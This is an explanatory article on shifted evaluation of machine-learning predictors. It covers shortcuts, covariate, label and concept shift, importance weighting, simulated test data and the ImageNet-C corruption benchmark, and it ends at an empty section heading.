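# Testing predictors on data that differ from their training data

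## Why a held-out test set is not enough

Machine learning is a way of building programs from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. Many of these programs are predictors. A predictor is a function f that takes an input x (a photograph, say) and returns an output f(x) (the name of the object in it). Developers usually measure a predictor's quality by setting some of their examples aside, training on the rest, and counting how often the predictor is right on the examples they set aside. In a shifted performance evaluation, or shifted evaluation, the tester instead takes the test examples from a source that differs from the training data in some chosen way, and reports the average score there. The test photographs might have added noise, or come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Testers do this because the usual score measures less than it appears to, since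 the examples set aside come from the same source as the training data.

### Risk and the held-out test

Suppose that inputs X and labels Y come from a fixed probability distribution P, the training distribution. P stands for the whole process behind the data: the cameras, the websites, the hospitals, the people who did the labelling. Nobody can write P down, and researchers only ever have samples from it. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction. In classification the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over P:

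R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

Training is a search for an f with a low average loss on the training set. That average is a bad estimate of the risk, because a predictor that had memorised its training examples would score perfectly. Researchers therefore use a held-out test set, a further sample from P that plays no part in training, and call a test on it an iid evaluation, for "independent and identically distributed". Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the one simple trick on which the field depends. The split owes much of its standing to DARPA, the US defence research agency. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, DARPA had spent years funding work on machine vision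 and translation that promised a great deal, and could not tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s it began to require concrete problems, public training data and scores on unseen examples.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also state when the average loss on a test set is a fair estimate of R_P(f). The test data must be independent of the predictor, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

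A short formula gives the uncertainty in a measured accuracy, and so how many test examples are enough. If a predictor is right on a fraction a of n independent test examples, the standard error is √(a(1−a)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. In an example from Oberlin College course notes, an accuracy of 0.7 on 100 examples has an interval of ±9 percentage points, which is too wide to separate most competing predictors. With n = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046, and the interval narrows to about ±0.9 points.

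An iid evaluation can very precisely measure a predictor's aggregate performance on future data from P. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a contract covering that performance. The evaluation gives no guarantee about any other distribution, however large the test set from P is.

### ImageNet

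Many experiments on shifted evaluation use the same image collection, ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made it a standard. The full collection held about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. The competition used 1,000 of these as classes, including 120 breeds of dog, and from 2012 it supplied 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images with hidden labels. The organisers found the photographs through Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check them. Each image has one official label.

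The competition scored entries by top-5 error. A predictor could name five classes per image and was right if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this can be generous, since a list of miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan counts as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification contest. Researchers now mostly quote top-1 accuracy on the validation images, the share for which the predictor's first choice matches the label. *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes twenty standard vision models, lists AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, at 56.5%, the widely used ResNet-50 at 76.1% and the more recent ConvNeXt-Base at 84.1%. With 50,000 images, the sampling error on these figures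 is about ±0.4 points or less, which is too small to explain the gaps between them.

ImageNet only roughly meets the conditions for an iid evaluation. The organisers gathered the validation images separately from the training images, though by the same method, and researchers have spent more than a decade choosing designs by their ImageNet scores, which weakens the required independence. The labels are also worse than they once seemed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set, judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, and found that a third of the images fit more than one class.

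In an earlier part of the same project, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rescored several models on new labels for 625 of ImageNet's classes. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at 90%, even though the new scoring was more lenient because it accepted any valid label. EVA-02 was right under both sets of labels on only 84.4% of images, so nearly six points of its original score came from matching official labels that the new annotation rejects. The classifier had probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes, which raised its score on validation images labelled the same way.

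### Shortcuts

Training and test data share regularities, such as labelling habits, that may not hold in the outside world. Relying on one of these will not lower a predictor's held-out score. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label under P but not under some other distribution that matters.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures arranged the same way. When theKShapes were moved, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where stars and moons appear and nothing useful about their shape. A rule that counted white pixels would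 also have done well on the held-out pictures, since the moons were smaller, and so would a rule based on shape, which is what a person would have wanted. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right answer. As Geirhos and colleagues concede, the people who set the task decide which solution is the intended one.

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it, and the ink shows up in photographs. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 skin images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the inked photographs to show only the lesion.

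| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Benign moles correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% |
| With ink, cropped | 100% | 97.2% |

The ink raised the number of false alarms among benign moles from 17 to 58. The sample is small, but the 95% intervals for specificity (76.0–89.8% without ink and 36.7–55.2% with it) are far apart. The model also detected one more melanoma in the inked set, as expected if ink raises every score.

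Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network treated ink as a sign of cancer because inked lesions were over-represented among the melanomas in its training images, but they did not test this. Cropping the photographs left 3 false alarms, fewer than the 17 in photographs that had never had any ink, so it did more than remove the effect of the ink. Either something else around the lesions was also causing false alarms, or the tighter framing helped for some other reason.

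### Equal scores, different predictors

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the problem illustrated by the ink from the one illustrated by the stars. A doctor's decision to mark a mole may draw on things the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history. If the training photographs record that decision, the ink carries information about the diagnosis, and the predictor with the lowest possible risk under P has to use it. The ink becomes useless only when the network takes part in the diagnosis, before any doctor has marked the mole. Relying on the ink therefore improves the iid score but makes the predictor worse in the clinic.

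The stars and moons example has no such conflict. The rule based on shape and the rule based on location do equally well under P, and the training procedure happens to return one of them. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with about the same risk under P.

Their simplest illustration comes from epidemiology. In a standard model of an epidemic, an infection spreads at a rate β and each infected person stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people I grows as

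dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing from early case counts except the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 for a rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days, and also for a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. Both versions fit the early data and would fit a held-out sample of it, so a forecaster who has only the early counts cannot tell which is right. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and under 5% in the second.

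Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, compared with two in this model, so predictors can tie in far more ways. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed of a training run can produce a predictor with different shortcuts. An iid evaluation cannot break such ties, and a test that could must include cases on which the tied predictors disagree.

### Three kinds of stress test

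D'Amour and colleagues use "stress test" to mean an evaluation on inputs selected or constructed to probe a particular behaviour. They distinguish stratified, contrastive and shifted evaluations, and the skin photographs can illustrate all three.

A stratified evaluation sorts an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the scores of the groups. A clinic could divide its photographs into those with ink and those without, and calculate the false-alarm rate for each group. Fairness researchers do the same with skin type. This method needs no new data, but the photographs still come from P. If nobody at the clinic ever marked a benign mole, there are no photographs for measuring false alarms on inked moles. Groups can also be small, and with 100 photographs in a group the interval is again about ±9 points.

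In a contrastive evaluation, the tester makes one or more altered versions of a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not, or fails to change when it should. Winkler and colleagues had the data for this because they photographed every lesion twice, with and without ink. Their totals show that the ink turned at least 41 benign moles into false alarms. The number could be higher if the ink also corrected some false alarms, and only a comparison of the paired photographs would reveal it.

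In a shifted evaluation, the tester draws a test set from a new distribution P′, different from P, and reports the average performance on it. The quantity of interest is now R_P′(f), the expected loss under P′ instead of P. The rates that Winkler and colleagues published for inked photographs are of this kind, with P′ a population of lesions that all have ink beside them. The new examples don't need counterparts in the old data, so a tester can change the camera, the hospital or the way photographs are collected, which can't easily be changed in an existing picture. D'Amour and colleagues note that research on robustness relies mainly on tests of this type, and some reporting standards for medical AI already require them.

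## How a shifted distribution is defined

The tester has to know what differs between P and P′, not just that they differ, and whether the difference affects any shortcut the predictor might be using.

In a well-known example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so the classifier can do well by recognising the background. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a version in which the developer discovers this only after trying the classifier on cows in the desert and camels on pasture.

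The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common under P, and that the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 90% of the photographs of each. One predictor uses only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time for every combination of animal and background. The table gives their accuracy under P and under three shifted distributions.

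| Test distribution | Background reader | Shape reader |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 85% |
| Backgrounds reversed, so that 10% agree | 10% | 85% |
| 80% cows, photographs of each animal as before | 90% | 85% |
| Every animal on snow | 50% | 85% |

An iid evaluation favours the background reader, and reversing the backgrounds reveals its shortcut. Raising the share of cows to 80% does not reveal it, because the background still agrees with the animal in 90% of cow photographs and 90% of camel photographs. The score is therefore 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 90% = 90%. A tester who tried only this shift would learn nothing about the shortcut, even though P′ differs from P. On snow, the background reader gives every photograph the same answer and is right half the time.

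### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual names for shifts come from splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors, which can be done in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The product P(X)P(Y|X) describes drawing a photograph and then its label. The product P(Y)P(X|Y) describes drawing an animal and then a photograph of it. Each named shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.)

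| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | More of the photographs come from dusk |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Cows become more common |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | Labellers used to write "cow" for photographs with both animals, and now write "camel" |

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns models that track what students know, uses these definitions. It describes concept shift (or concept drift) as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a predictor is meant to estimate.

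In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the definitions then in use and found that some authors required P(Y|X) to stay fixed under covariate shift, while others required it to change. One paper gave two conflicting definitions. Their own proposal also considered whether X causes Y or Y causes X. They argued that in credit card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines the label, so it makes sense to consider a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the natural change is in P(Y), with P(X|Y) fixed.

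A shift that changes only one factor in one factoring can change both factors in the other. If X is only the background of the photograph, a label shift to 80% cows also changes P(Y|X). The probability of a cow rises from 0.90 to 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.97 given grass, and from 0.10 to 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31 given sand.

A label shift changes accuracy only if the predictor is better on some classes than on others. A predictor that is right on 95% of cows and 75% of camels scores 85% under P, where the two are equally common, and 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% when 80% are cows. The tester can calculate the new accuracy from the accuracy for each class on the ordinary test set, so testing a pure label shift requires no new data.

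Reversing the backgrounds is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what X is. If X is the whole photograph, and anyone can see which animal is in it, the reversal is a covariate shift: P(Y|X) stays the same, but P(X) changes because cows on sand used to be rare. If X is the background alone, it is a concept shift, because half the photographs still have grass but the probability that grass means cow drops from 0.9 to 0.1. For a predictor that uses only the background, the reversal is in effect a concept shift, whatever the tester calls it.

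Newer definitions allow for more than one change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes "sparse joint shift", in which the label and a few of the features change together, while the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. This fits the reversed backgrounds well, because the pairing of animal and background changes but photographs of cows on sand look the same as before. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) covers another combination, equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

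### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A different pair of terms gets closer to the shortcut. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, look at features that do not cause the label, such as the background, and separate two things that can happen to them. In a diversity shift, the test data contain values that never occurred in training (snow). In a correlation shift, the same values occur in both, but their relation to the label has changed (the reversed backgrounds). For a feature z with distribution p in training and q in testing, they define

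D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values of z that occur in only one of the two

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over values of z that occur in both

with integrals in place of the outer sums for continuous features. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either set.

In the reversed test, grass and sand each have probability ½ before and after the shift, so the square root is ½ for both. The inner sum for each is |0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9| = 1.6. This gives D_cor = ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 and D_div = 0. Moving every animal to snow gives D_div = 1 and D_cor = 0.

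Real images don't come with a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell whether a labelled example came from the training set or the test set, and calculate diversity shift and correlation shift on the features it learns. The estimates depend on which features the network learns, though Ye and colleagues report similar values across several architectures. They found that most of the existing test collections have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, which contains the same kinds of object in different artistic styles, has mostly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are red or green and the link between colour and label flips at test time, has mostly correlation shift.

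They then compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed to cope with shifts. On the collections with mostly diversity shift, the best method averaged 71.1% and ordinary training 70.5%. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two kinds of collection, so a good score under one kind of shift is weak evidence of a good score under the other.

### Three ways to construct P′

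Once the tester knows what should change, there are three ways to get the data. In one, which D'Amour and colleagues express as a formula, the tester draws (x, y) from P, applies a transformation T to the input, and keeps the label, so that P′ is the distribution of (T(x), y). ImageNet-C works this way, adding noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet photographs. If T swapped grass for sand and sand for grass in every photograph, 90% agreement would become 10%, and P′ would be the reversed distribution in the table.

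The tester chooses the transformation T and its strength, and has the original of every altered photograph, so any difference between the two versions comes from T. But these choices don't guarantee that the result looks like something a camera would record, or that the label still holds, since enough noise can make the animal in a photograph unrecognisable.

The tester can also reweight the photographs or use only some of them. This leaves the images unaltered and lets the tester control the proportions of any recorded attribute, such as the background, but it can't produce a combination of attributes that is missing from the data.

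Finally, the tester can collect new data under a changed procedure. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in unusual positions and settings. With this method, P′ has no formula, and the tester knows it only through the samples collected. D'Amour and colleagues call this way of defining P′ less formal. The tester controls little beyond the instructions. If a photographer looks for cows on beaches, the cows may also be of another breed, further away, or in brighter light, and any of these differences could explain a lower score. But the new photographs can also contain important changes that nobody would have thought to write into a transformation.

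Subsampling can restore some of the lost control. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared chest X-rays from two makes of scanner. The patients also differed, so the researchers dropped X-rays at random until both sets had the same mix of pneumonia cases and age groups. This removes the label shift and the age difference, but it can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

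### Importance weighting

Reweighting has an exact justification, and its cost is easy to calculate. The risk under P′ is a sum over all possible examples, and multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) turns it into an average under P:

R_P′(f) = Σ P′(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ P(x, y) · [P′(x, y) / P(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y) = E_P[w(X, Y) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The ratio w(x, y) = P′(x, y) / P(x, y) is the importance weight, which measures how much more common an example is under P′ than under P. In a covariate shift, the factor P(y|x) cancels and the weight is P′(x)/P(x). In a label shift, it is P′(y)/P(y).

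When the backgrounds reverse, the distribution of photographs for any given animal and background stays the same, so a photograph's weight depends only on whether its animal and background agree. Photographs that agree fall from 90% of the total to 10%, so each gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Those that disagree rise from 10% to 90%, so each gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Out of 1,000 photographs from P, about 900 agree and 100 disagree, so the weights add up to about 900 × 1/9 + 100 × 9 = 1,000.

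These weights reproduce both scores in the table without any new photographs. The background reader is right on only the 900 photographs that agree, which now have a total weight of 100, so it scores 10%. The shape reader is right on 765 of the 900 and 85 of the other 100, so it scores (765 × 1/9 + 85 × 9)/1,000 = 85%.

These scores now rest mostly on 100 photographs. The effective sample size is a standard way to express this:

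n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × (1/9)² + 100 × 9²) = 1,000,000 / 8,111 ≈ 123

If all the weights were equal, the formula would give 1,000. With an effective sample of 123, the 95% interval around the shape reader's score is about ±6.3 points, compared with ±2.2 for the unweighted test. Subsampling does slightly worse, because keeping all 100 photographs that disagree and 11 of those that agree leaves 111. The uninformative shift to 80% cows, with weights of 1.6 and 0.4, reduces the effective sample much less, to about 735.

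A stronger shortcut leaves fewer photographs that can expose it. If the background agreed with the animal in 99% of photographs under P, reversing that agreement would leave an effective sample of about 10. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) point out the same problem in Adult, a standard set of census records, where a shift towards older people has to rely on the few in the data.

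Reweighting fails at 100% agreement. A cow on sand has probability zero under P, so its weight is undefined and the test set contains no such photograph. Every photograph in the test set agrees and gets a weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1. If the tester divides by the total weight, as software often does, the background reader gets an estimated score of 100% on P′, where its true score is 10%. The only sign of the error is that the weights average 0.1 instead of 1. The derivation works only if P(x, y) is above zero wherever P′(x, y) is. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention a real case in lending, where applicants whom an earlier model rejected are missing from the data for the next one.

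A tester who also controls the training can avoid this problem by creating the gap deliberately. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of the middle of 40 datasets, trained predictors on the remaining data, and tested them on the removed regions. This creates a diversity shift using existing data, but each new P′ requires training a new predictor.

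The weights can also be wrong even with plenty of data. A tester who has only unlabelled inputs from P′ usually assumes a covariate shift and estimates P′(x)/P(x). Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, users became less active, and in another, a fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of them. Both changes lower the recorded activity, but only users who have lost interest are more likely to cancel.

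The table compares reweighting with optimal transport by their average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Optimal transport here matches each new record to an old one and assumes that the label has not changed.

| What happened | Assume no change in score | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
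| Pipeline fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds, but otherwise does worse than assuming no change. The recorded inputs alone aren't enough to choose between the assumptions, so somebody has to find out whether the users or the pipeline changed.

### Families of shifts

Testing on a single P′ also does not show how far the distribution must shift before a predictor fails. Let a be the share of photographs in which background and animal agree. The background reader scores a and the shape reader scores 85%, so they tie at a = 0.85. A tester who lowered the agreement from 90% to 86% would still rank the background reader first, even though the shift is in the right direction.

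It is therefore useful to define a family of distributions P_t, where P_0 is the training distribution and t measures the size of the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) treats the case where the direction of the shift is known but its size is not, and assumes that the distance between P_t and P_0 grows with t. In van Breugel and colleagues' simplest family, one variable changes by an amount s (for example, everyone becomes s years older), and all the other variables keep the same distribution given that variable. The result is a label shift if the label is the variable that changes, and a covariate shift if all the inputs change.

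Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, build families around a process that could plausibly change. In their main example, a predictor diagnoses a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. Doctors order more tests for sick people, so the order is itself a clue, and the predictor depends on the hospital's testing policy. They write the probability of a test as

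P_δ(test | age, Y) = σ(η(age, Y) + δ₁Y + δ₀(1 − Y))

where Y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, η is the present log-odds of a test, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Setting both δs to zero gives P. The tester limits the size of δ and searches for the shift that does the most damage. The limit matters, because without one the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

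Reweighting could estimate the loss for any δ, but the estimate can become noisy very quickly as δ grows. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near δ = 0 with a quadratic, whose coefficients they estimate from ordinary data. They tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, shifting how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick go with age and gender. Because they could generate the shifted faces, they could measure the true accuracy under a shift. The worst shift they found using the quadratic lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching with reweighting produced milder shifts, under which the estimated accuracy was 82.1% but the true accuracy was 88.9%, probably because the search tended to select shifts where the reweighting estimates were noisy.

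Their method handles changes in how often attributes occur together, but not changes in what a face with given attributes looks like, such as those caused by a new camera. The tester also has to know the labels of the shifted examples. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) moves the average of a chosen variable up or down within the range of the data. The altered records have no true labels, so the tester can see whether the predictions stay stable but can't calculate accuracy.

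### Simulated test data

When real examples are scarce, a tester can generate them. Van Breugel and colleagues train a generative model on the available test data, choose a new distribution for one or more variables, and have the model fill in the rest of each record. They score the predictor on the generated records and repeat the process with several generators to see how much the score varies. In their experiments, the estimates under shift were closer to the truth than those from real data alone. Their explanation is that the generator learns relationships from the whole dataset and can apply them where records are few. The method assumes that those relationships still hold there.

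Stammel and colleagues used generated images to predict how a change of scanner would affect the performance of pneumonia classifiers. Their generator takes an X-ray, infers what is specific to that patient, and redraws the image as if it came from the other scanner. Across 18 classifiers, the change in performance on the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real X-rays from that scanner. The best of five simple alterations, such as blurring or raising the contrast, had a correlation of 0.30.

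That correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Performance fell in one direction of the scanner change and rose in the other, so a method could get a high correlation just by distinguishing the two directions. The rank correlation was 0.49, against 0.13 for the best simple alteration. On mammograms, the generated images underestimated the drop for one scanner almost as badly as the simple alterations did. The generator must also be trained on images from the new scanner, although those images don't need diagnoses.

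Image generators can also produce shifts that vary smoothly in strength. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) adapted a generator so that it could, for example, add a chosen amount of snow to a picture of an ImageNet class. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such shifts and found that the ranking of the classifiers could change with the strength of the shift as well as its type, so testing at a single strength can be misleading.

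Their work also shows that a generator can introduce shifts of its own. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of generated pictures with no added shift, and 74% after they adapted the generator to imitate ImageNet. Strong effects sometimes removed the object, so they filtered the pictures. An existing filter threw out 36% of the good pictures, compared with 12% for their own filter. The existing filter's losses included many of the hard pictures, which made the classifier look more robust than it was.

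*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) notes that simulation lets a tester vary lighting, weather or background one at a time, but that the conclusions depend on how faithful the simulation is. A simulation can look realistic to people without being faithful enough. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a neural network distinguished real photographs from generated ones with very high confidence, even though many of the generated ones were photorealistic. The two kinds of image may hardly overlap, in which case any generated test set contains an unintended diversity shift. Even so, the paper found that errors on generated images gave at least a rough indication of errors on real ones.

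### Measuring the distance between P and P′

It would be convenient to have a single number for how far P′ is from P. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives two options. One is the change in a predictor's risk, R_P′(f) − R_P(f), which depends on the predictor. The other is a distance between the distributions themselves, and there are many of these:

- Total variation is half the sum of |P′ − P| over all possible examples. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.8 for the reversed backgrounds and 0.3 for the shift to 80% cows.
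- The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(P′/P) under P′. It is infinite if P′ includes anything that P lacks.
- Maximum mean discrepancy is the largest gap between the averages of any smooth function, from a chosen class, under the two distributions.
- The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to move the probability in P until it matches P′. It works even when the two don't overlap, but somebody has to decide how far apart two photographs are.

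Measures of shift are hard to interpret without some experience of their scale. For a single variable, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the traffic data of *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), a distance of 0.02 corresponded to a 12% difference between the distributions, and a distance six times as large corresponded to only twice that difference.

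Estimates of shift become unreliable for images, which have thousands of variables. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that two samples from the same high-dimensional distribution can look far apart. The error in the usual estimate of the Wasserstein distance shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d) for N examples in d dimensions, so halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. They correct for this by subtracting the measured distance between two halves of the same sample, which should be zero.

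Chen and Xia also deal with a gap in the definition of concept shift. If P contains no cows on sand, then P(Y|X) for such a photograph could be anything, and there is no fact about whether it has changed. They pair each test input with nearby training inputs and compare the labels of the pairs, which gives a bound of the form

error under P′ ≤ error under P + A × (covariate shift) + B × (concept shift)

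where A and B depend on how sharply the predictor and the loss can change. They applied it to a contest in which thousands of entrants had struggled to predict the heat stability of unfamiliar enzymes. After training on 60 enzyme families and testing on 120 others, they attributed the failures mainly to concept shift. On PACS the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the test error.

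A statistical test for whether P and P′ differ at all has limited use, since a predictor may still do well on slightly different data. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) therefore tests whether the distance between them exceeds a chosen threshold.

A shift can be harmless even when the distance is large. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts in tabular data, reports benign shifts in income and hospital readmission records, and notes that the distance has no sign. In the cow and camel example, the total variation distance is 0.1 whether the agreement between background and animal rises from 90% to 100% or falls to 80%. A predictor that uses only the background scores 100% after the rise and 80% after the fall.

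## Transforming the test inputs

To test a predictor on transformed inputs, a tester chooses a transformation T, checks that the original label still fits the transformed input, applies T to held-out inputs, and scores the predictor on the results. The label check is easy to skip, but without it, correct predictions are scored as errors wherever the original label no longer fits.

### ImageNet-C

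Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known test of this kind from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They wrote 15 algorithms that damage a photograph:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
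- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images in all. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also added random variation within each level, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

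They define a classifier's corruption robustness as its expected accuracy over a distribution C of corruptions:

E_{c∼C}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]

Ideally, C would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those frequencies, and ImageNet-C weights all 15 types equally.

The severities range, in their words, "from negligible to pulverizing", and a given severity of fog hides more than the same severity of brightness. To make the types comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E_{s,c} is the top-1 error rate under corruption c at severity s, the Corruption Error is

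CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E_{s,c}^AlexNet

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. A low mCE may only mean that the classifier was good to begin with, so they also measure how many errors the corruption adds, by subtracting the error on clean images at each severity:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σ_s (E_{s,c}^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet)

The average of these is the Relative mCE. Here are some invented error rates for one corruption, with AlexNet's real error on clean images:

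| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 24% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The Corruption Error is 250/350 ≈ 71%. The relative version is (250 − 5 × 24)/(350 − 5 × 43.5) = 130/132.5 ≈ 98%. The new classifier makes fewer errors than AlexNet on the damaged images, but the damage raises its error rate by almost as much (an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for AlexNet).

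The real results followed the same pattern.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that mCE fell mostly because accuracy on clean images improved. JPEG compression, for example, raised AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 47%, which gives ResNet-50 a Corruption Error of 77 and a relative Corruption Error of 132. Some later designs did better. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones.

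The conclusion about ResNet depends on measuring robustness as the error on damaged images minus the error on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich published AlexNet's average error for each corruption, so the scores can be converted back into ordinary error rates. AlexNet is wrong on about 79% of the damaged images and ResNet-50 on about 61%, so the damage raises their error rates by 35 and 37 points. But AlexNet had only 56.5 points of accuracy to lose, and under impulse noise it was wrong 92% of the time. AlexNet keeps 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%, which looks like a real improvement. Relative mCE penalizes accurate classifiers when the baseline has little accuracy left to lose.

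The number of corruptions mattered when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a standard denoising filter. Running it on every image before classification raised the mCE of ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 82.1. The filter could be expected to help with the three kinds of noise, but they thought it probably also smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise, slightly blurring images with the other twelve types of corruption.

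### Training on the test corruptions

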